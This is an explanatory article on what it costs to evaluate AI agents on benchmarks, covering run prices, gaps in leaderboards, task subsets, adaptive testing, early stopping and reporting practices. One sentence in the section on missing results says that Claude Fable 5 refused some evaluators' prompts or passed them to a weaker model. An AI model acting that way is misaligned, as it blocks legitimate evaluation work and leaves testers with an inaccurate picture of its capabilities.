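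A company choosing an agent needs to know the price it would pay after any discount. Technical measures used in place of price can be misleading. For example, Mistral promoted a model with a chart of active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token. By that measure, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 2 13B looked about equally expensive, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

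Researchers who don't care about dollars still have to control for how much compute each agent uses. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an agent scored higher because it was better designed or because it made more attempts. When two agents use the same model, researchers can compare them at equal numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, which doesn't depend on prices. When the models differ, no single unit is fully satisfactory, so it is safer to report several.

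ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions an agent takes in a game, a measure that doesn't depend on prices or tokens. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The count measures how much experience an agent needs to learn a game, but not how much computing it uses between moves.

A spending limit can also hide what an agent is able to do. SWE-agent's developers limited their coding scaffold to $4 per task. Under that limit, an agent that needed $5 to fix a bug would fail, just like one that could never fix it. This is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether an agent could do something dangerous, since a determined attacker might spend far more than $4.

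Limits on what a leaderboard displays can have the same effect. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude all 12 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, including the one that scored 99.9%.

Evaluators can score an agent at several cost limits from a single run by setting a high limit and recording how much each successful rollout cost. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks for up to $1 each, another 20 for between $1 and $4, and another 10 for between $4 and $20. Its score is 40% with a $1 limit, 60% with a $4 limit and 70% with a $20 limit. A buyer can use the score that fits their budget, and a safety researcher can use the highest.

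The lower figures are accurate only if the agent would have behaved the same way under those limits. An agent told it has $1 to spend may skip its final checks or give up on a hard approach sooner. To learn how well it manages a small budget, evaluators have to tell it the limit and run the test again.

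## How the price of a run decides what is reported

Every score on a leaderboard costs money to produce, so the price of a run also affects which results exist and how reliable they are.

### From a few dollars to thousands

The table gives the price of running one agent once through a whole benchmark. The April figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. In *EarlyEval* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues collected the June figures for three models tested with the OpenHands scaffold. The July figures are the prices per task in a post by Artificial Analysis (2026), multiplied by the benchmark's 91 tasks.

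| Benchmark | Tasks | Price of one run | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | 50 | $0.31 to $180 | April 2026 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 to $510 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | April 2026 |
| GAIA, on HAL | 165 | $7.80 to $2,829 | April 2026 |
| GAIA, with OpenHands | 165 | $122 to $1,305 | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 to $935 | June 2026 |
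| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | June 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects | 91 | $950 to $2,030 | July 2026 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | about $5,500 | April 2026 |
| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | April 2026 |

A typical run costs far less than the most expensive ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a median of $140 for a GAIA run on HAL, and the medians for seven HAL benchmarks add up to about $800. The $2,829 GAIA run was also poor value, because its o3-based agent scored only 28.5%.

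Running PaperBench with an agent built on o1, a model from 2024, costs about $8,000 for the agent's model calls, $1,320 for grading by o3-mini and a few hundred dollars for rented GPUs. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the agent's model calls.

A test can become more expensive even if the price per token stays the same. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, cost $1,498 in late 2025. The Decoder reports a cost of $4,970 for Opus 4.8, which has the same token prices. Some of the increase may come from changes to the index.

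The effect of changing the tests is clearer for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model cost $2.72 per index task in September 2026 at its second-highest effort setting. With a new version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists $10.85, about four times as much.

### Missing results

HAL has no result for Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the evaluations would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of their study, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The estimate probably covers several runs. Two runs of Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $3,187 in total, and Opus's tokens cost five times as much, so the same runs with Opus would have cost about $16,000.

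*cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, names evaluation cost as the reason it doesn't cover every combination of model, scaffold, reasoning effort and benchmark.

Gaps like these can distort an average. The OpenHands Index, a leaderboard run by the scaffold's developers, covers five benchmarks but averages only the ones a model has completed (OpenHands, 2026). A model that scored 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% would average 60%, but if nobody had paid to run the last benchmark, it would average 65%. OpenHands also publishes the number of benchmarks completed, so readers can see when results are missing.

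Results can also be missing for reasons other than price. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* has results on only one benchmark, although the model's tokens cost a third as much as Opus 4.1's. The HAL team has paused adding models while it studies reliability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, several independent testers couldn't evaluate it fully because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the private questions.

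Outside tests are uncommon. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run by the benchmark's own operators because the scores didn't come from AI companies. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* attributes the shortage of such tests to their price. A comparison of six agents on PaperBench with three runs each would cost about $171,000, which few universities could afford. Kapoor and colleagues also blame slow and unreliable software. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take someone a week.

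### Shrunken tests

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the agent writes code to replicate a paper but nobody runs it. This halves the cost of the agent's work to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, OpenAI made this version because many groups could not afford the full one. Not running the code changes what the benchmark measures, since code can look complete and still fail to reproduce a result.

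HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified uses only 50 of the 500 tasks. Cost is probably the reason, although Kapoor and colleagues don't give one where they introduce the subset. Running Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks would have cost about $13,500, based on its average cost per task on the subset.

The smaller set makes scores much less precise. Kapoor and colleagues list these results for two models with the SWE-agent scaffold:

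| Model | Solved | Score | Standard error | Cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 36 of 50 | 72% | 6.3 points | $464 | $12.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 of 50 | 68% | 6.6 points | $1,351 | $39.75 |

Sonnet leads Opus by two tasks. The standard error of the difference would be 9.2 points if the two models' results were independent, and 6.5 points if they had a correlation of 0.5. Even if Sonnet solved every task Opus did plus two more, a sign test would give a 50% probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance.

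If the true gap between the two agents is 4 percentage points and the correlation between their results is 0.5, detecting the gap with 80% probability takes about 1,030 tasks. That is about twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains, and running both agents on them would cost about $37,000.

The ranking by cost is much more reliable. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the total cost of identical runs varied by between 2.4% and 8.4% on two coding benchmarks. Variation on 50 tasks could be larger, but it would not produce a threefold difference. A buyer choosing between these two agents should therefore take Sonnet, even though nobody knows which is more accurate.

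Price per token explains all of that cost difference. Opus 4.1's tokens cost five times as much as Sonnet 4.5's, but its run cost only 2.9 times as much, so Sonnet probably used more tokens. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) finds a similar pattern across more agents. On SWE-bench Verified, cost per successful run separated four of eight pairs of neighbouring agents with similar scores, but mostly because of token prices and how much the models wrote.

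### More tasks or more attempts

An evaluator with some money left can test the agent on new tasks or repeat the old ones. The better choice depends on where the uncertainty in the score comes from.

Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of solving task $i$. Let $V$ be the variance of those chances across tasks, and let $W$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures the luck in a single attempt. With $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the score is

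$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

With one attempt per task, $V + W$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's average success rate. Miller assumed values for $V$ and $W$ in a worked example, but both can be estimated for real agents from Bjarnason and colleagues' data. Each agent's ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so their scores differ only by chance, with variance $W/500$.

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | $W$ | $V$ | Luck's share |
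|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 point | 0.05 | 0.17 | 23% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 0.06 | 0.17 | 26% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 0.11 | 0.11 | 50% |

Luck seems to account for between a quarter and a half of the variance. These shares are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

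Now suppose that unused tasks already exist and each attempt costs $a$ dollars. A budget of $B$ pays for $B/a$ attempts, so $n = B/(aK)$ and the variance becomes

$$\frac{a}{B}\left(KV + W\right)$$

For a given budget, the standard error is smallest when $K = 1$, so the evaluator should attempt every available task once before repeating any. Suppose HAL had spent another $1,351 on Opus 4.1. If luck accounts for half the variance, a second run on the same 50 tasks would have cut the standard error from 6.6 points to 5.7, while running 50 new tasks from the other 450 in SWE-bench Verified would have cut it to 4.7.

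Repeats make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write. If each task costs $c$ to write, the budget is $n(c + Ka)$, and the variance is smallest when

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c}{a}\cdot\frac{W}{V}}$$

A GAIA question took two hours of work, which would cost $100 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. With HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt and equal $V$ and $W$, someone testing a single agent should make about seven attempts per task. If 20 agents share the cost of writing each question, $c$ falls to $5 per agent and the best number of attempts falls to one or two. Developers of public benchmarks should therefore spend their money on more tasks, while a company testing one product privately should write fewer tasks and run each of them several times.

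Repeats are more valuable in two cases. When evaluators compare two agents on the same tasks, differences in difficulty partly cancel, so luck makes up a larger share of the remaining error. And if someone cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as the jobs a product does every day, $V$ drops out and repeating the set is the only way to reduce the error.

Artificial Analysis generally repeats its smaller tests more times. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists five attempts per task on sets of 40 and 100 tasks, three on coding sets of 66 and 132, and one on a set of 657. AA-Briefcase is an exception, with only 91 tasks and one attempt at each. Price is a likely reason, since five attempts per task would have cost about $10,000 for Claude Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the choice.

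Few researchers can afford to repeat every run. For *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, running all 32 combinations three times would have meant 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers instead ran the eight baselines and nine of the 24 other combinations three times, and the remaining 15 once. They chose the nine partly because these were cheap to repeat, so the expensive combinations tended to be checked least.

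*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on the one task it studied, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling apart two agents that use the same model takes between 39 and 113 runs of each.

### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Repeats also show whether an agent is reliable, which a single run can't. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ attempts at a task, the usual estimates are

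$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task has a pass@2 of 96% and a pass^2 of 54%. Evaluators average these numbers over all the tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues report both for two agents:

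| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If the first agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would succeed five times in a row only 0.5% of the time. The actual figure is 15.5%, which means the agent solves some tasks almost every time.

A buyer should look at pass@k if something can check the results and pick out a success, and at pass^k if every failure reaches a customer. Comparing one agent's pass@k with another's pass^k can make the worse agent look better. The first agent's pass@5 is higher than the second's pass^5, although the second agent is far better on both measures.

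Reporting only the best of several runs can hide the same problem. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but Qwen's other runs showed that it couldn't reproduce that score reliably. *ORAgentBench* (2026) avoids this by publishing the average, pass@3 and pass^3 for an agent run three times. It also describes the spread between the runs but doesn't give a confidence interval, which is sensible with so few runs.

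*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running each agent eight times would raise the cost of a study like HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000, and calls this the price of a statistically credible evaluation. Eight runs would be enough to estimate pass^8, but if luck accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variance, they would reduce the standard error of the scores by only 12% to 25%. Running eight times as many tasks once each would reduce it by 65% for the same running cost, though somebody would have to write the extra tasks.

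### What is known about selective reporting

Researchers themselves say that high prices lead them to skip or shrink tests and leave out repeats, so this effect is well documented. There is much less evidence that developers run a test several times and publish only the best result. GAIA's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena provide examples, but neither shows how common the practice is on agent benchmarks.

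*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that control physical machines, warns that a published budget may cover only the successful run and leave out rejected candidates and abandoned runs. It gives no count of the papers that do this. When a paper reports one score and one cost, readers usually can't tell whether anything was left out.

On 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, reporting only the best of three runs would overstate an agent's true average by an expected 1.3 points. On a 50-task subset with a score near 70%, it would overstate it by about 3 to 4 points, as much as Sonnet 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1. Using a smaller test to save money therefore makes selective reporting cheaper and increases how much it can raise the score.

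High prices might also discourage hidden runs. Twenty hidden runs of a $10 test cost $200, while twenty of PaperBench would cost $190,000. The biggest companies could still afford that, and an outsider would need $9,500 for a single run to check their score. So expensive tests probably have fewer hidden runs overall, but outsiders are also less able to expose them.

The most expensive models are also the most likely to be missing from the results, and nobody knows whether this makes them look better or worse. On Online Mind2Web, for example, Opus 4.1 might have scored highest, or it might have cost $8,000 a run and still scored below GPT-5, which cost $171.

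### Shared logs

If researchers publish their logs, others can answer new questions without paying for new runs. Kapoor and colleagues released all of HAL's logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. OpenHands publishes a full trace of every run on its index, including the cost of each model call.

Others have already saved money by reusing existing runs. Ndzomga studied 242 HAL runs that had cost about $46,000, taking the results and costs from HAL's own data. The study is therefore not an independent reproduction of HAL, although *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls it one. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 rollouts with known outcomes from three benchmarks. At HAL's average price per rollout, producing that many would have cost about $39,000.

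The article estimates that testing agents on fewer tasks cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Using each expensive result twice would halve it, so for agents these numbers don't support the article's claim that reuse would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. The stronger argument for sharing results is that it doesn't make the test smaller.

Logs of old runs can't show how a new model will do, and they expose selective reporting only if developers upload every run. Leaderboards could require developers to register each run before starting it, as medical journals require for clinical trials. Anyone could then see which registered runs had no published result.

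### Who should pay

AI companies often help pay for outside tests by giving researchers free credits to use their models. HAL's team thanks OpenAI and Google for such credits. The credits make more testing possible, but they give a company some influence over the researchers who test its models, since the company could stop giving credits after a bad result.

There is no sign that the credits biased HAL's scores. The leaderboard includes the $2,829 GAIA run on which OpenAI's o3 scored 28.5%, a result OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted to advertise. A subtler risk is that credits affect which tests HAL runs. The model that HAL left out of Online Mind2Web for budget reasons was made by Anthropic, which isn't among the companies HAL thanks for credits. Kapoor and colleagues don't connect the two facts, but a leaderboard with free access to only some companies' models could easily end up with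 such gaps.

Companies also work with evaluators before releasing a model. Artificial Analysis, for instance, helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5.1. Evaluators in this position should disclose the arrangement and keep the right to publish whatever they find. It would be safer still if all the companies paid into a common fund and an independent group decided which models to test.

Public money avoids the conflict of interest with the companies, and it already supports some of this research. Bjarnason and colleagues ran part of their study on Sweden's national academic computing infrastructure. They collected 60,000 rollouts, which would have cost about $110,000 at HAL's average price. But all three models they tested can be downloaded, and they ran two on their own systems. A public supercomputer can't run Claude or GPT, because their developers don't release them, so a public evaluator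 needs cash or credits to test the strongest agents.

Philanthropic organisations and Princeton University provided most of HAL's funding. Running a study of HAL's size eight times would cost $320,000, a small research grant for a government. A public funder could reasonably start with the results that are missing because of price, and fund additional tasks before repeating the whole study eight times.

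## Cutting the cost of an evaluation

Evaluators can make a benchmark cheaper by running fewer of its tasks or by stopping rollouts before they finish. Both methods estimate the result of a full run. The estimate may rank the agents correctly but get their scores wrong, so evaluators need to decide whether they care about the ranking or the scores.

### Why question sets shrink more than agent tests

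*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) cites earlier work that used only 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, the standard multiple-choice test, a 140-fold reduction. For agent benchmarks, Ndzomga's recommended method drops 44% to 70% of the tasks, only a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction.

Most of this difference is arithmetic. The precision of a random subset depends mainly on how many tasks it contains, and much less on what share of the benchmark they make up. If an agent solves a fraction $p$ of a benchmark's $N$ tasks and the evaluator runs $k$ of them, the standard error of the estimated full score is

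$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}}$$

The table shows how many tasks keep this error to 5 percentage points for a score near 50%.

| Tasks in the full benchmark | Random tasks needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 100 | 140-fold |
| 500 | 84 | 6-fold |
| 165 | 63 | 2.6-fold |
| 50 | 34 | 1.5-fold |

An agent's result on one task is also a weak predictor of its result on another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between two tasks, across agents, ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. There are also few past results to learn from, since each of the HAL benchmarks has results for only 13 to 38 agents.

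### Random subsets

The simplest method is to draw some tasks at random and report the share that the agent solves. It needs no past results. The evaluation software for the OpenHands scaffold can do this, for example by drawing 50 or 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in subset scores using real rollouts from six OpenHands runs with different models and settings. The study built 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks each and compared subset scores with full scores. The typical error was 7.3 points with 25 random tasks and 3.7 points with 75.

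A developer who draws one subset and keeps using it could see much larger errors. For a typical draw of 25 tasks, the largest error on any later run was 13.8 points, and for one draw in 20 it was at least 22.4 points.

Past results help a lot in choosing which tasks to run. Ayyad and colleagues grouped tasks by how many earlier runs had solved them, then drew from each group in proportion to its size. This cut the typical error with 25 tasks from 7.3 points to 5.0. Grouping tasks by code repository instead barely changed the error.

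### Tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved

Tasks that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help to rank agents. Ndzomga therefore keeps only those that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved. Suppose five agents have each attempted ten tasks:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Share solved | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | No |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | No |
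| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 80% | No |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 60% | Yes |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 60% | Yes |
| 6 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 40% | Yes |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 40% | Yes |
| 8 | ✓ | | | | | 20% | No |
| 9 | | | | | | 0% | No |
| 10 | | | | | | 0% | No |
| Score on all ten | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | | |
| Score on tasks 4 to 7 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | | |

The four tasks rank the agents in the same order as all ten, but four of the five scores change, and A's lead over E grows from 60 points to 100. An evaluator should therefore publish the ranking without the raw subset scores.

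The perfect match in this example overstates how well the smaller set ranks agents, because the tasks were chosen using results from the same five agents. Ndzomga avoided this by leaving out the agents under test when choosing the tasks. The next table compares the resulting rankings with those from random subsets of about the same size. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order as the full benchmark, and 0 means no relationship.

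| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | Rank correlation | Average random subset | Worst random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench, airline section | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
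| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, an average random subset does about as well as the rule. The rule helps more on CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web, and it avoids the risk of picking a random subset that gives poor rankings. Most of the benefit comes from dropping the hardest tasks. Keeping only the easiest tasks worked nearly as well as the rule, while keeping only the hardest gave the worst rankings of any method.

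These correlations can hide mistakes near the top of a leaderboard. If a subset orders 90% of pairs correctly among 32 agents, about 50 of the 496 pairs are in the wrong order. Most of those pairs are probably agents with similar scores, and people argue about those comparisons most.

For the six HAL benchmarks in the table, Ndzomga estimates a typical saving of $447 per agent, out of about $723. This estimate assumes that the kept tasks cost as much as the others, and it excludes the full runs needed to start. For those runs, Ndzomga suggests five to ten agents for a first estimate and about 15 for stable results. If an operator tests 20 agents and runs the first ten in full, the overall saving falls from 62% to 31%.

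The rule fails when few tasks have medium difficulty. On SciCode, the scientific programming benchmark, only four of 65 tasks qualified. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall within the range, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75%, then to 15–85%.

### Subsets that resemble the whole benchmark

*cua-speedrun*, a study of computer-use agents' speed, looks for a small set of tasks with the same mix of results as the whole benchmark, rather than keeping only middling tasks. It describes each task by past agents' scores on it. A program starts with one subset and swaps tasks in and out as long as each swap makes the subset's mix of score patterns more like the full benchmark's. It repeats this from 100 starting points and keeps the best subset.

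The researchers then chose the smallest subset whose ranking of agents had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full benchmark's. For OSWorld, this was 50 of 295 tasks, which cut agent time by a factor of 6.6. For its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, it was 52 of 63 tasks, so the saving was small.

With 50 OSWorld tasks, the average error for an agent left out of the selection was 2.2 points. But it was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, so the 2.2 was probably luck. Random draws of 50 tasks, spread across difficulty levels, had an average error of 4.0 points. Nine test agents are too few to show that the more elaborate method is better with about 50 tasks.

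Ayyad and colleagues select tasks using logs of what agents did as well as whether they succeeded. They group tasks by past successes and remove words from the logs that reveal the outcome, such as "tests passed". A language model then turns each log into a list of numbers, so that similar logs get similar lists. From each group, they take the tasks closest to the group's average.

With 25 tasks, this method reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3, a smaller gain than grouping had already given. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on a lucky draw. Its largest error was 8.6 points, compared with 15.9 for an unlucky draw from the same groups. A developer could get some of this protection more simply by checking several random subsets against past runs before choosing one.

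If some tasks cost much more than others, the number of tasks removed is a poor guide to the saving. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates agents that look for security flaws, instead sets a budget, such as 40% of the cost of a full run, and picks the subset of tasks within that budget whose scores best track the full scores.

### Item response theory and adaptive testing

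School and university exams have long used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The result tells the evaluator most about the agent's ability when $p(1-p)$ is largest, which is at $p = 0.5$. At 30% or 70% it is 84% of that maximum, and at 95% only 19%. This is the reasoning behind Ndzomga's rule. But a task that half of past agents solved may be far too easy for a new one. Adaptive testing solves this by choosing tasks during the run:

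1. Estimate every task's difficulty from past runs.
2. Assume that the new agent has average ability.
3. Run the task that the agent has closest to a 50% chance of solving.
4. Re-estimate its ability from all the results so far, and choose the next task.
5. When the budget runs out, use the model to predict results on the remaining tasks.

The last step is essential because the chosen tasks aren't typical of the benchmark. Suppose an agent passes 120 of 200 chosen tasks, and the model estimates that it would pass 70% of the other 319. The estimated full score is $(120 + 0.7 \times 319)/519$, or 66%, although the agent passed only 60% of the tasks it attempted.

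She and Lin tested this on an agent at Meta that answers employees' questions about data. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. They had 574 runs from 52 days of development, and used the first half to build each method and the second half to test it. To choose their best fixed subset, they ordered the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each.

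| Method | Average error, 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions | Rank correlation, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4 points | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.957 |
| Fixed subset | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.972 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.972 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.982 |

Adaptive testing that assumes a single ability did worse than random sampling when limited to 50 questions. The version in the last row, which allows for an agent being good at some kinds of question and bad at others, was the most accurate at every size.

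She and Lin nevertheless chose the fixed subset for everyday use. A fixed subset can run in parallel, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for one result before choosing the next question. Developers can also compare answers to the same questions from one version to the next. She and Lin accepted an extra 0.4 points of error on 200 questions in exchange for these advantages.

### Stopping a rollout early

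These methods all run each chosen task to the end. *EarlyEval*, by Shi and colleagues, instead stops a rollout once the outcome looks clear. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing a solution that was already correct.

Two small classifiers were trained on past rollouts with known outcomes, one to estimate the probability of success and the other the probability of failure. After every step, they estimate these probabilities from features of the rollout so far, such as repeated actions, error messages and the number of steps since the last edit. If either probability reaches a threshold, the software stops the agent and records the predicted outcome as the agent's result.

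On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping with a threshold of 95% ended about a third of the rollouts early. It saved 26% of steps, 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and changed agents' scores by 1.1 points on average. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of steps but increased the average change to 4.1 points.

The effect on scores depends on which classifier makes the mistakes. At the 95% threshold, the success classifier stopped 20.4% of rollouts and was wrong about 6.1% of those, while the failure classifier stopped 14.4% and was wrong about 3.3%. The average score therefore rises by

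$$0.204 \times 0.061 - 0.144 \times 0.033 = 0.008$$

or 0.8 points, which matches the average that Shi and colleagues report.

On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the success classifier almost never reached the confidence needed to stop a rollout, so nearly all the mistakes were successes recorded as failures. The average agent's score fell by 0.9 points, but Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 1.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.2. This kind of early stopping can shrink the lead of strong agents because they have more successes that can be misrecorded.

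An evaluation can combine early stopping with a subset of tasks. Dropping 58% of tasks and then 26% of the remaining steps would leave 31% of the original work. The real saving would probably be smaller, because outcomes are likely to be hardest to predict on tasks of medium difficulty.

### When a new kind of agent arrives

All these methods except simple random sampling assume that new agents find the same tasks hard as past agents did. If a new agent solved all ten tasks in the example, it would score 100% on the four kept tasks. Agent A also scores 100% on those four but can solve only eight of the ten, so the subset can't show that the new agent is better.

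An agent with an unusual scaffold could rank much lower on the four kept tasks than on the full set. If it solves tasks 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, it scores 70% on the full set, more than B, but 25% on the kept tasks, the same as D.

Predicted rankings usually lose less accuracy than predicted scores when the agents being tested differ from those used to choose the tasks. Ndzomga predicted full benchmark scores from subset results and averaged the accuracy over several methods of choosing the subset. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in scores for new agents in general, but 50% for agents with a scaffold that hadn't been used to choose the tasks. The rank correlation fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. On Online Mind2Web, some score predictions for a new scaffold were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

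She and Lin found a similar contrast when they saved money by reusing old results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, they copied its usual result. When this left about 39% of the questions to run, the average error was 4.6 points, far worse than for 200 random questions, but the rank correlation was 0.963, slightly better than for the random questions. Copied results don't change when an agent improves, but they affect the scores of similar versions in much the same way.

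A subset of questions can estimate scores accurately and still rank agents poorly. She and Lin applied their fixed subset, unchanged, to 299 runs from five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.5 points, almost the same as for the original agent. For 51 runs from one family, the error was still only 1.7 points, but the rank correlation fell to 0.51. Random subsets did little better for this family, with a correlation of 0.62. Its runs probably had very similar scores, so small errors could reorder them. Developers often have the same problem when they compare successive versions of one agent.

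New scaffolds also made the other methods less useful. Ayyad and colleagues' log-based method had no clear advantage over grouped random draws at 50 or 75 tasks once the scaffold changed. In *EarlyEval*, the recommended settings saved 25% of steps on Terminal-Bench with a model new to the classifiers, but 18% with a new scaffold. The classifiers rely on the timing of actions in a rollout, including when the agent edits and tests, and the scaffold determines much of that timing.

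### Small subsets and hold-out sets

Shrinking a test makes it easier to overfit. If task results are independent, the best of 20 equally good agents would score about 13 points too high by chance on 50 tasks, compared with 5.4 on 300. Tasks of middling difficulty make this worse, because scores near 50% vary the most by chance. *cua-speedrun* publishes its list of 50 OSWorld tasks, which lets others repeat its tests but also shows developers which tasks to tune on.

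The subset can also overfit the past agents used to choose it. *cua-speedrun* used a coding agent to search for better ways to choose 32 tasks and predict the full score from them. The coding agent tried 34 methods on results from six models. The prediction error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but it rose from 3.90 to 4.00 on a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw.

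Choosing the most informative tasks in a private hold-out set requires running several agents on all of them, which exposes every task to the providers of any commercial models involved. Ndzomga also asks benchmark operators to publish a table of every agent's result on every task. That would be valuable for a public benchmark, but with a private one, developers could use the table to learn which of their answers were right. Operators of a private set should not publish the table until they retire the tasks.

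It is safer to choose the small subset from the public tasks, use it for development, and save the hidden tasks for full runs. An operator with many hidden tasks could also draw a new random subset for each round. A pool of 500 would supply ten sets of 50 without repeating a task. Nobody could tune on a set in advance, and the operator could choose it without past results, but comparisons between rounds would be less precise.

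### A rule for choosing between a subset and a full run

A subset is good enough if all of the following are true:

- The result will guide development, and nobody will publish it as a benchmark score.
- The agent has a familiar scaffold and is about as strong as the agents whose results determined the subset.
- It solves roughly 20% to 80% of the subset, so there is room to see a change in either direction.
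- The difference between the two versions is larger than the subset's margin of error.

For She and Lin's fixed subset of 200 questions, the average error of 1.4 points implies a standard error of about 1.75 points. If the errors of two versions are independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 5 points. The true margin may be smaller because similar versions tend to have similar errors on the same questions. This margin covers only the error from skipping questions, not the uncertainty in the full run.

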